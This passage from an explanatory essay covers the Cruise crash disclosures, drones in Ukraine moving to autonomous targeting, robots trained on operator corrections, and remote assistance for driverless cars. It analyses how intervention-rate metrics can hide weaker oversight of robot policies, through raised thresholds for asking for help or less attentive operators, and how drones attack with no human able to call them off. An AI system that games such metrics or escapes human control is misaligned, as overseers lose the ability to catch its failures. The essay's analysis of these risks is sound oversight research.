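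Koopman also thinks that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that one in this car could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact. Exponent's finding about human drivers supports him on the dragging, because a person in the seat would have felt the car run over something. His claim about the first impact is weaker, because the driver would have had to notice the danger in the next lane and brake early. The Tempe crash had shown that a company cannot count on a safety driver to be watching.

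### What remote staff knew and regulators did not hear

One remote assistant later told a Cruise interviewer that they had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and that "you could see and hear the bumps". Another had seen the car already pulling over. Yet based on the remote team's description, Cruise first classified the crash as a minor collision, and it took two hours to upgrade the classification. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer worked out from data held by the Arizona center that the car had moved with the woman underneath.

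Quinn Emanuel found no sign that anyone at Cruise had interviewed the contractors who were connected to the car until more than a week after the crash. Quinn Emanuel's own lawyers never interviewed the two assistants, because they learned of them only after mass layoffs, when one declined and the other did not reply. The only record of their accounts is the earlier interviewer's notes. A contractor at the scene had seen blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths behind the car. As in Uruzgan, people low in the chain had crucial facts that did not reach the people making decisions quickly enough.

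More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met the federal road-safety agency NHTSA and the DMV on October 3. In notes from a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer called it the "biggest issue candidly", but the team planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". During the NHTSA meeting, the presenter's internet connection kept failing, and nobody described the part of the video that the officials couldn't see properly.

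An NHTSA official asked whether remote assistants could detect that a pedestrian was trapped, and the Cruise engineer said yes. No one told the officials that this car had moved off before any assistant could help. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video a few hours later, but its first two written reports to the agency didn't mention that the car had dragged the woman, although the rules required a description of events after the crash. Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her, even when its senior staff knew otherwise.

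The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It said that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement at their meeting, that the video it saw had ended too early, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise employees said they had played the full video. Quinn Emanuel could not establish conclusively which version the DMV saw, but thought the evidence favored the employees' account, at least about what they had tried to show. City officials saw the whole video on the day of the DMV meeting and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

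Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. That conclusion calls for some caution because the firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024) also points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. In November 2024, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following month.

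## 2022 to 2026: drones in Ukraine take over the last part of an attack

In Ukraine, pilots' video so often froze a few hundred meters short of the target that both armies began to let software finish the flight. An attack drone that loses contact with its pilot will probably miss or crash, because it cannot stop and wait as a driverless car usually can.

### The broken link

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both sides have come to rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by live video, often straight into the target. The pilot needs one radio signal for the video and another for the commands, and the enemy can jam either with radio noise. The military news site Trench Art quotes Jajcay, a veteran of a drone team in Ukraine, who called standard FPV drones "highly susceptible" to jamming and came away "a bit disillusioned".

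CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, puts the success rate of manually flown strikes at around 10 to 20 percent, rising to around 70 to 80 percent when software steers the drone to its target. At those rates, a unit would need on average five to ten manual drones per hit, but only one or two guided ones. This roughly matches the study's finding that units which once used eight or nine drones per target now often need one or two. The figures are rough, because some come from people who make the drones and a success could mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

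Some drones avoid jamming without handing the flight to software. They trail a thin optical fiber that carries the picture and the commands, so radio noise doesn't affect them and the pilot keeps control to the end. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes how both armies turned to fiber while their guidance software was still unreliable. But the fiber physically tethers the drone, and each drone still needs a pilot. Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, so it wants to free up its pilots as well as protect their signal.

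How much the software has to do depends on where the jamming is. If the link fails only near the target, the pilot can select the target first and let the software fly the last stretch. But one Ukrainian manufacturer told the institute's sources in 2024 that Russian jammers along the front line made it hard to keep a connection from launch. A pilot who loses the video that early can't select a target, so the drone has to navigate by itself and perhaps find its own target.

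### What the pilot still chooses

Some of this automation leaves every decision to people. Software keeps a small drone level by adjusting its motors many times a second, while the pilot chooses the target and the path. As long as the control link holds, the pilot can turn the drone away at the last instant.

Jammers also block satellite signals, so navigation software locates the drone by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the ground. A person still chooses the destination before launch. If the drone has no link, nobody can call off the attack after that. A decision to strike a fixed target, such as an ammunition depot, may still be sound when the drone arrives hours later, but nobody will know who has entered since. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reported that Ukraine did not intend to let its long-range drones select targets any time soon, because they spend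 so much time over Russian cities.

With terminal guidance, the pilot may have to make the final decision earlier in the attack. The pilot clicks on an object on the screen, perhaps a soldier or a bunker, and the drone keeps heading for it even if the link then fails. The pilot still chooses the particular object and can override the software while the connection lasts, but can't change or stop the attack once the connection is lost.

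As the software improves, that last chance comes earlier in the attack. CSIS reported that the range at which drones could recognize targets had grown from 300 meters to an average of one kilometer in combat, and up to two in good conditions. At 20 meters a second, a drone covers 300 meters in 15 seconds and a kilometer in 50. In 50 seconds, a soldier can surrender or a civilian car can pull up beside the target.

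The software can also lose the target the pilot chose. In combat footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armored vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Early systems followed a patch of pixels, and a shadow or a row of trees could make them lose it. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes guidance modules, told the Kyiv Independent that its newer software recognizes the target and can keep tracking it through such interruptions. This should prevent some misses, but the software might follow the wrong vehicle if a similar one comes out from behind the trees first.

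Software that recognizes classes of objects can also help at the start of an attack, by suggesting targets. A source close to the manufacturer of the Bumblebee, an American FPV drone, told Janes (2026) that it identifies possible targets "which the human operator then chooses from". The same company's longer-range Hornet highlights objects, and an operator approves one before the strike, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*. In both cases the human is in the loop, because the operator can refuse every suggestion and, while the link holds, change their mind after accepting one.

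The same recognition software can also be used without such approval. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, describes two common uses of models trained on its data. In one, an operator picks the target and the drone steers itself for the last part of the attack. In the other, a drone enters a designated area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry does not specify whether that logic includes a human's approval. If no approval is required, the person who sends the drone decides only where it will search, for how long and for what kind of object. If the drone has no link to an operator, nobody can call it off after launch.

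Using a group of drones also requires deciding how to divide the work. In the Ukrainian groups described in *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones*, software uses each bomber's distance to the target, remaining battery and munitions to determine when it acts. The drones keep attacking until they recognize that the target is destroyed. A human may have chosen the target, but no longer decides how many times the drones attack it. With a working link, a commander could stop the group between bombs.

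### From this truck to any truck

A pilot who steers a drone until impact decides to hit a particular truck at that moment. A pilot who uses terminal guidance decides to hit that truck within the next minute, whatever happens around it. A person who sends a drone to search an area decides to hit anything there that looks like a military truck until the battery runs out. This last decision depends on predicting everything the drone might encounter. The prediction can be good on a stretch of road that only one army uses, but very bad in a town.

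It also depends on categories that software can tell apart. Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that the cheap cameras on Ukrainian drones let software distinguish a tank from a human but not much more. Telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, "has not been solved". A surrendering soldier is even harder to identify, because he may look the same as he did a minute earlier except for his hands. CSIS quotes a captured Russian who saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered. A soldier in that position needs a person watching the video to recognize that he is surrendering.

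The ministry reports that its detection system finds 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time, but its announcement gives no false-alarm rate. Without that rate, readers can't judge whether a drone should act on what the system finds. Suppose an area contains 10 enemy vehicles and 90 other objects, such as farm machinery and wrecks. The system would find 7 of the vehicles. If it also wrongly flagged one in ten of the other objects, it would add 9 false targets, and more than half of its 16 detections would be wrong. An analyst could sort through these, but a drone that attacks whatever the system detects would also attack the false targets.

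### Learning from the pilots' footage

Developers train this recognition software on video that pilots have recorded. Ukraine has more than 9,000 drones in the air, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) put the combat footage at over two million hours, growing by more than five terabytes a day.

Very little of the footage is ready for training. People first have to find the useful frames and mark what is in them. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that this is among the slowest and most expensive parts of the work. The ministry's main labelled collection, Avengers Labs, holds five million frames, equal to about 56 hours of video at 25 frames a second. Labellers can take single frames from each flight, so the collection covers many more flights than that suggests, but most of what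 the pilots filmed has probably never been labelled.

The collection grows as the war goes on. Most of its frames come from DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield information system, and the software trained on them now processes more than 100,000 drone video streams each month. The software needs new footage because Russian crews add cages, improvised armor and camouflage to their vehicles. The Center for European Policy Analysis points out that software trained on older images may not recognize a modified tank.

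Ukraine has a separate data collection for aircraft. On January 20, 2026, the government announced the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform named after its defense-technology program and built on Palantir software. The platform is meant to speed up systems that detect and intercept Russian assets "without human intervention", according to Hubina (2026) in *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data*. It holds ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, especially the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. By June, more than 100 Ukrainian companies were using it, according to the Ministry of Defence in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

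In March 2026 Ukraine also opened its battlefield data to allies. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defense minister at the time, spoke of "millions of annotated images collected during tens of thousands of combat flights" (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). Partners get data suited to a particular task, while the government keeps control of the full database. Britain signed up in August, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*. Video from Ukrainian pilots may therefore help guide weapons in other wars.

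Like Project Maven's, these collections label objects. Nothing in the ministry's descriptions suggests that they also record pilots' commands or decisions not to attack. The ministry lists tanks, artillery, air defenses, infantry and aerial targets, but no category for attacks that a pilot called off. United24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* describes videos of attacks on soldiers and vehicles, including footage of a soldier jumping and a driver swerving to escape.

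Some of the raw footage must show pilots turning away, but like a delivery robot's log, it would not show whether they did so because of a white flag or a low battery. Unless someone adds the pilot's reason, a frame of a man with his hands up is just another labelled picture of infantry, and it trains the software to find such men more reliably.

### How far the autonomy has gone

People who disagree about the autonomy of these drones often define the word differently. CSIS found that Ukraine had no formal definition of autonomy, and that Ukrainians often call any unmanned system autonomous. Manufacturers also have a reason to exaggerate. Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI, because a company has to sell something and an AI system "sounds really cool and sexy".

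Terminal guidance has come into routine use fairly recently. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale, and one Ukrainian manufacturer testing the technology called it "raw". The year before, Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built. Janes's source said Ukraine had received tens of thousands of Bumblebees by April 2026. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported a three-month total that averages more than a hundred a day. The institute's assessment was reasonable when it appeared, but it is now out of date for terminal guidance.

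Rozouvan describes the Hornet as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, while United24 Media describes an operator approving each one. Both can be true, because the operator's role depends partly on policy, as with Anduril's Altius. A unit might drop the approval step without changing the drone much, so a large number of Hornets is evidence that terminal guidance is widespread, but not that attacks without approval are.

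The only public evidence of Ukrainian drones choosing human targets by themselves comes from trials. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) recounts what the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that year about a 2024 mission. Ten quadcopters flew to the front near Chasiv Yar, programmed to attack whatever they found. They sent back no video and could not be recalled. Piloted drones later found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy has an interest in the story because he builds such systems and wants the rules loosened, but it would be a strange admission to make up.

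Ukrainian rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, though officials and manufacturers have discussed relaxing them. Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, with no reported deaths. Those tests are hard to reconcile with the prohibition unless it has exceptions for tests or for targets other than people.

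Russia appears to have gone further. In May 2025 a Ukrainian specialist observed a group of six Russian drones with wings painted different colors so that they could recognize one another. The Institute for the Study of War reported that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones of this type a day in test groups, and that they selected targets without an operator's authorization. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identifies a drone, the V2U, that behaves this way. Ukrainian engineers who took apart intercepted V2Us found none of the communication equipment an operator would need to control them.

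On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone of another type, the Molniya, exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports evidence that nobody was steering it. The roughly six drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. Ukrainian experts examined the computer from the drone that killed the three and found stored images of the terrain, along with code that they said showed what kinds of targets the drone had been trained to attack.

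A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could call off the attack. It alone does not prove that software chose the target, since a drone can also fly blindly to fixed coordinates. The argument for autonomous selection therefore depends on the Ukrainian experts' reading of the code. They believe that an operator chose the gas station and left the software to find propane tanks there. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before it reached the tanks.

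On that account, a person decided to attack a gas station and the drone missed the station's tanks. The software did not mistake a student for a soldier. Because the drone was autonomous, the person who sent it had no chance to see who was standing there and turn it away, although someone willing to blow up a gas station might have gone ahead anyway.

Reports since then suggest that such attacks are becoming a regular part of Russia's campaign. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), which quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, reports that V2Us also struck gas stations in Kharkiv in May. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia attacked Kyiv on December 2 with drones that use autonomous guidance. However, only some Russian designs can also select targets, so a drone that guides itself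 to Kyiv may not have chosen its target there.

Many developers remain doubtful. Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen people in the field for *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. A National Guard programmer said "task-level autonomy" was in use, but nobody had made a drone that could search, identify, decide and attack reliably at scale. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces said that in battlefield tests the software regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot. The interviews are persuasive evidence that fully autonomous drones are not yet reliable, but an army might still use them, particularly against a city, where hitting almost anything would do damage.

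Announcements about the near future deserve less weight. The defense ministry wants computer vision on every front-line drone and says one company can automate 95 percent of a Shahed interception. The remaining 5 percent could be a trivial step or the decision to fire. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI center, expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026). He also told AP that the goal was efficiency and that it was "not about reaching 100% autonomy".

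### The argument over the last decision

Ukrainian officers who want more autonomy mostly want it to keep their own people alive. A specialist Russian unit called Rubicon hunts drone pilots, and a drone that needs less contact with its pilot lets the pilot stay further back. One pilot could also run several attacks at once. New operators can learn some autonomous modes in under a day, which helps an army that keeps losing experienced ones. In NV's *Hornet vs Zebra AI drones hunt Russian transport*, a commander in one Hornet unit says the unit now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it used to make in a week, partly because of the drone's AI. Accurate guidance may also spare bystanders, since a drone that loses its signal still carries explosives when it comes down.

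Critics can accept nearly all of this and still object to letting software pick the target. Most of the benefits come from navigation and terminal guidance, which leave the choice of target to a person. A higher hit rate also makes a wrong choice of target more deadly, because fewer of those attacks miss. And a pilot who learned the job in a day may have the authority and skill to click on a target but not know when the software is likely to lose it, and so lack the competence that meaningful oversight requires.

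Those on the military side reply that jamming may leave no choice. Beskrestnov expects jamming to cover all of Russia eventually, as it already covers Ukraine, and an army whose drones cannot strike without a link would then lose to one whose drones can. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, is alarmed by the same pressure and worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. The pressure is real but weaker for fixed targets such as bridges, which a person can choose before launch. Jamming favors autonomous selection mainly against vehicles and people, because they move during the flight, and people are the targets that software is least able to judge.

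The humanitarian objection also concerns who is responsible for a death. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that if software selects the target, responsibility could fall on the engineer, the manufacturer, the commander or the state, and that a drone without a link may leave no operator's log or video to help decide among them. Defenders of autonomy can answer that a commander who sends a drone into a marked area for a set time has made a decision that investigators can examine, and that human crews with full video have also killed civilians, as in Uruzgan. This defence is strongest where people are unlikely to be present. An interceptor over open country is attacking a machine, the Shahed, and software can follow its evasive turns faster than a pilot on a delayed link. The defence is weak in a trench, where the drone may find a medic or a man trying to surrender, and the commander's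 order would look just as lawful on paper.

Better records would help with accountability, but encrypting drones for security makes those records harder to read. The experts in Zaporizhzhia could read the drone's terrain images because its computer was not encrypted. CSIS reported that Ukrainian developers encrypt their drones' computers so that Russia cannot copy the software from a captured drone. An army can still decrypt the data on its own drones, but an outside investigator would need the army's help to find out what a drone was set to attack.

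## 2025 to 2026: working robots learn from their operators' corrections

A laundry robot that fumbles a shirt can usually stop and wait for help, which an attack drone cannot do. A person takes over for a few seconds, straightens the fold and hands control back. If the company records the correction and trains the next policy on it, robots will need less help later, which reduces the work that operators are paid to do.

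This does not have to eliminate jobs. If a company halves the rescues each robot needs but triples its fleet, its operators will have more work. Each robot still gets half the human attention it used to, which is risky unless it really needs less help.

### One turn of the loop

*Genie Centurion* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) describes a complete version of this loop, built at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot. In one task, a two-armed robot had to assemble a sandwich in eight steps, picking up and placing bread, ham and lettuce. An operator first recorded 20 demonstrations with two virtual-reality controllers, and the team trained a policy on them.

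The policy then ran the robot while a second program, Task Sentinel, used the current camera image and the instruction to estimate whether the current step was complete. If so, the robot moved on. If the step was still incomplete after a set time, the robot waited for a person. In one run, Task Sentinel detected that a slice of ham had landed in the wrong place and called the operator. The operator held down a button to return the robot to a position from up to three seconds earlier, then picked up the ham again with the controllers and gave control back to the policy.

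The log recorded when the robot was running alone, waiting, rewinding or under human control. The researchers trained the next policy only on the parts under human control, retrained Task Sentinel on the whole log, and redeployed both. In the early rounds, an operator watched one robot continuously. Once the policy had improved, Task Sentinel did more of the monitoring and one operator could handle two robots.

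Wang and colleagues had Task Sentinel look for completed steps because a finished step always looks much the same, while failures take many forms that change as the policy improves. This is a sensible choice, but a failure may go undetected until time runs out. If Task Sentinel wrongly judges a step complete, nobody gets a call. It could also miss damage done during a successful step, such as a glass knocked off the counter while the robot places the ham.

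The loop taught robots very well. The team compared it with ordinary teleoperation and with teleoperation in which someone deliberately disturbed the scene. The robot also had to insert a connector, heat food in a microwave and type on a small keyboard. Scores ran from 0 to 1 over ten trials, with partial credit. The final averages were 0.38 for ordinary demonstrations, 0.53 for disturbed ones and 0.93 for corrections. On the typing task, corrections reached 0.95, while neither alternative scored above 0.18. Ten trials is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this wide. The researchers' explanation is that a policy learns more from its real mistakes than from mistakes people stage for it.

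In the test with two robots, a human had to intervene in 47 percent of the recorded frames when the policy succeeded at 40 percent of sandwiches, and in 27 percent when it succeeded at 80 percent. By the fan-out formula, an operator needed for 27 percent of each robot's time can run at most three robots. At 47 percent, two robots would take up 94 percent of the operator's time, leaving almost none to check a robot that had not asked for help.

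Even so, Wang and colleagues rate the arrangement with the weakest policy at 1.86 out of a possible 2 for efficiency. They measure efficiency by how much data one operator can collect, and a robot that keeps failing still produces plenty of useful corrections. The rating would probably be lower if it measured how quickly the robot finished its task.

### The rescuer's skill

Corrections help only if the operator can do the task from a distance. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning*, Yan, Gongye and colleagues (2026) asked an operator to fit a disk over a pole with two millimeters to spare, and the operator succeeded only about 40 percent of the time. Engineers who record ordinary demonstrations can discard the failures, but an operator who takes over when the policy fails gets one chance, because nobody can reliably recreate the situation.

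Their remedy was a leader arm that cost about $1,000 and had an adjustable scale. At the coarse setting, the robot moves two centimeters for every centimeter the operator's hand moves, and at the fine setting it moves half a centimeter. The fine setting cut the typical sideways error during alignment from 6.5 millimeters to 2.4.

The researchers then trained policies on the same initial recordings plus an equal number of either full demonstrations or short corrections. With full demonstrations, the robot sorted colored cubes in 40 percent of 50 trials and fitted the disk in 60 percent. With corrections made through the new arm, those rates were 64 and 86 percent. Corrections made with a keyboard or virtual-reality controllers gave results in between. Recording the cube corrections took about four minutes, compared with more than twenty for the full demonstrations.

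So the same controls that limit how well an operator can intervene also limit what the next policy can learn. The learning method also restricts which corrections are useful. Yan and colleagues recommend corrections that refine what the policy already does, such as a more precise grasp, because their policy works poorly when a task is done in several different ways. An operator who thinks the robot should do the job quite differently, or should not be doing it, has no good way to record that as a correction.

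### From steering to grading and coaching

The San Francisco company Physical Intelligence trains its robots on their own unassisted attempts as well as on corrections. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, in which a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. From these marks, a program learns to estimate how far the robot is from finishing at any moment. The software labels an action positive if it improves the robot's prospects enough, and negative otherwise. The policy trains on both kinds of action with the labels attached, and engineers then run it with the label set to positive.

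On two of the harder tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, this practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations of the task. Success rates rose above 90 percent on every task except varied laundry.

The software skips the assessment for human corrections and labels them all positive. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but they also write that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. A clumsy correction therefore enters the data as a good example. This could happen fairly often on delicate tasks, judging by the operator who missed the pole in six out of ten attempts.

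Some policies improved without human corrections. One learned to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, succeeding 97 percent of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts, with no new demonstrations. People still had to judge the attempts and reset the scene. They now influenced the robot by deciding what counted as success rather than by correcting its movements. This is real control, but they exercise it only after each attempt is over, and it covers only what they think to check. If the graders look at the collar and ignore the speed of the arm near someone's face, their grades won't teach the policy to be careful there.

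Physical Intelligence released its next major model, *π0.7*, in April 2026 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). The company trained it on human interventions and on the runs of earlier models, including failures. Annotators scored the quality of each run from 1 to 5 and marked the segments that contained mistakes. When the robot is working, the model is asked for quality 5 and no mistakes. Unlike Sirius, this method lets annotators catch errors that the operator missed, without having to rescue a robot at the same time. When the researchers left out either the earlier models' runs or the annotations, performance dropped on every task they compared.

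A person can also talk this model through a job it has never done, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The coach gives one short instruction at a time and the robot controls its own movements, so a coach working from a distance would be providing remote assistance. Engineers can then train another policy on the coach's instructions, and with that policy giving the instructions, the robot does the job without a person. Software can therefore learn to advise by copying people, just as it can learn to steer, and a company that moves its operators from driving to advising may later automate the advising too.

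### Rescue as a running cost

Weave Robotics makes Isaac 0, a robot that folds laundry. According to Sacra's *Intervention decline drives Weave margins*, an investor analysis, a remote specialist spends five to ten seconds fixing the fold each time the robot gets stuck. Weave pays for the specialist's time, so its profit margin depends on interventions becoming rarer as the fleet grows. Improving the robot usually lowers the intervention rate, but Weave would also save money by raising the threshold for calling a specialist.

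Robohorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a Weave robot at a laundry ran by itself 92 percent of the time. The remaining 8 percent is 288 seconds in every hour. If each rescue took five to ten seconds there too, a person was stepping in 29 to 58 times an hour, or once every minute or two. One specialist could then serve at most 12 robots, and only if no two robots ever got stuck at the same time.

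Warehouses have adopted the same arrangement. Physical Intelligence says another customer, Ultra, packs online orders with robots, a job Ultra had considered impossible to automate because the items, packaging and machinery vary so much. People step in when a robot needs help, and their interventions become more training data, according to AI Engineer's profile of the company behind the models.

By October 2026 Physical Intelligence was selling the loop as a service. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes customers who upload recordings, train a model on the company's computers, test it on their own robots and use the failures to decide what to record next. Almond, a robot maker, took four days to get its robot to smooth the edges of parts used in the robot's own assembly. Another firm, Actor, has a wheel loader in Utah that fills dump trucks with nobody in the loader's cab.

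Fast retraining improves the robots, but an operator learns over weeks where a robot tends to fail, and a new policy can make that knowledge wrong overnight. Most of the robots in the announcement also ran on models hosted in the cloud, and some had trouble with their network connections. If a robot's policy and the person who helps it remotely depend on the same connection, one fault can cut off both, so the robot needs a way to stop safely on its own.

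### A stranger in the house

Homes vary far more than laundries, and robots still often fail in them. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that humanoids made by the company Figure completed 56 percent of trials in 30 homes they had never been in. The chores included tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as complete only if the robot finished the whole task. A model trained without Figure's dataset of human behavior completed 9 percent. This is rapid progress, but at that rate a household robot would leave nearly half of such chores unfinished unless someone helped.

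1X, which opened orders for its NEO humanoid in October 2025, planned to have its own staff provide that help by controlling the robot remotely during chores it had not yet learned. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said owners would have to approve these sessions, could mark areas of the home as off limits, and could have people blurred in the operator's view. 1X made these promises before it had delivered any robots to customers.

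This kind of approval gives the owner real authority, but it may cover less than the owner thinks. Training a robot on corrections requires the recording after the operator's session has ended. Genie Centurion uploads images from several cameras to cloud servers, and annotators mark where each step begins and ends. A company that did the same in homes would be showing the inside of the home to people the owner had not approved. Owners should therefore be able to consent to a rescue without also consenting to the recording being used for training.

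An owner also cannot consent for everyone else in the house. A guest, cleaner or child may think the robot is acting alone when a stranger is watching through its cameras. Telling them would be technically easy, because Genie Centurion's software already labels when a human has control, and the same signal could turn on a light on the robot. In a factory or warehouse, the employer can explain the arrangement to everyone on the floor, though staff may find it harder to refuse than a homeowner would.

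Protecting privacy in the home can also weaken oversight. An operator who sees only a blurred figure may not notice that a child is reaching for a hot pan. If operators connect only during scheduled sessions, strangers can't see into the home for most of the day, but nobody is watching if the robot gets into trouble at another time. The best compromise is probably to restrict who can connect and what data the company keeps, while giving the person in control a clear enough view to prevent an injury.

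### What a falling intervention rate can hide

A drop in human intervention, which companies like to report, doesn't necessarily mean that a robot has learned a better policy. *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cut intervention nine- to tenfold without producing a better policy. A person demonstrated each task once. A helper program then found the objects in the camera image, adapted the recorded movement to their new positions, and did most of the remaining demonstrating and correcting. The person intervened only when the robot was about to fail.

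On four tasks, the resulting policies succeeded about as often as policies trained with HG-DAgger, Sirius and a similar method. The operators rated their workload less than half as high, although they still had to watch throughout. But another program had taken over most of the corrections, so the human intervention rate during training, taken alone, would make it look as if the robot had become ten times more independent.

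The intervention rate can also rise while a policy improves. In the last round of Genie Centurion's typing task, the score rose from 0.85 to 0.95, but the intervention rate also rose slightly because the researchers deliberately used rewinding more.

A drop in interventions can hide problems. In a made-up example, a company's robots fold 1,000 loads of laundry a week, and weekly interventions fall from 100 to 50. Any of three changes could explain the drop.

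| Per 1,000 loads | At the start | Better policy | Higher threshold for asking | Less attentive operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loads that would fail without help | 100 | 50 | 100 | 80 |
| Failures that a person prevents | 90 | 45 | 48 | 45 |
| Interventions the robot did not need | 10 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Total interventions | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Failures that nobody catches | 10 | 5 | 52 | 35 |

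The company could truthfully announce in all three cases that interventions had halved. If the policy improved, uncaught failures halve too. If the threshold was raised, the robots are no better than before and five times as many bad loads get through. If operators became less attentive, perhaps because each now has more robots, customers are worse off even though the policy improved by a fifth.

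Checking loads that nobody touched would expose the problem quickly. An inspector who examined 200 of the 950 at random could expect to find about one bad load if the policy had improved, eleven if the threshold had risen and seven if the operators had become less attentive. That sample is large enough to distinguish an improved policy from the other two explanations, but too small to distinguish reliably between those two.

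To separate them, the company would have to log every change to the threshold. Engineers could then apply the old threshold to the new recordings and count how many extra calls it would have produced. The company could measure operators' attention by planting known faults, as it could for people reviewing an AI agent's work, as long as it also recorded how many robots each operator was responsible for at the time.

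Unneeded interventions are harder to identify because the operator's intervention ends the robot's attempt, so nobody sees whether it would have recovered. If the worst outcome is a badly folded shirt, the company can pick a few cases at random and let the robot continue without help. If the robot is handling a pan of hot oil or a person is in its way, engineers have to rely on simulation, as Google did to assess its safety drivers' takeovers.

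Weave has published a useful second measure, missed grasps. Sacra reports that after the company's laundry recordings went into the model's general training, interventions fell by 50 percent and missed grasps by 42 percent. A missed grasp is an error whether or not anyone steps in, so the similar drop is fairly good evidence that the policy itself improved, provided Weave counted grasps the same way throughout. Customers would also want to know how many badly folded shirts they received before and after the change.

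## December 2025 to November 2026: what remote assistants decide for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless cars log what their remote staff do, so they could publish figures like the ones Weave gives for its laundry robots. In February 2026 a US senator asked seven of these companies how often people help their cars, and none would tell him.

The senator, Edward Markey of Massachusetts, sent 14 questions to Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, Nuro, May Mobility and the driverless-truck company Aurora. A day later, at a Senate hearing, Waymo's chief safety officer disclosed that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Markey's office published its findings at the end of March in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The companies' replies are also public, in a file that opens with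 *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

### What the companies disclosed

The companies gave several reasons for keeping their request rates secret. In its letter, Waymo called the rate a trade secret and argued that it would mean little, because the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. May Mobility wrote that companies have no standard way to count these sessions, so the numbers could mislead.

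May Mobility's argument is reasonable, because California's disengagement reports showed how easily people misread a single rate when companies count differently. But Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed the car's driving plan. That is much closer to what an outsider needs to know, and no company gave him that figure either.

Motional came closest, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now. If its cars made ten other requests a day in both periods, requests about obstacles fell from 90 a day to fewer than one. If the other requests increased, requests about obstacles fell by a smaller proportion. Motional's remote assistants also help to automate their own advice, as the coaches of Physical Intelligence's robots do, because the company turns the paths they review into training data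 to reduce the need for assistants.

The companies were more open about where their staff work and whether those people can move a vehicle. The latency figures below are one-way, and some come from later correspondence with Markey's office.

| Company | Latency (milliseconds) | Location of remote staff | Can remote staff move the vehicle? |
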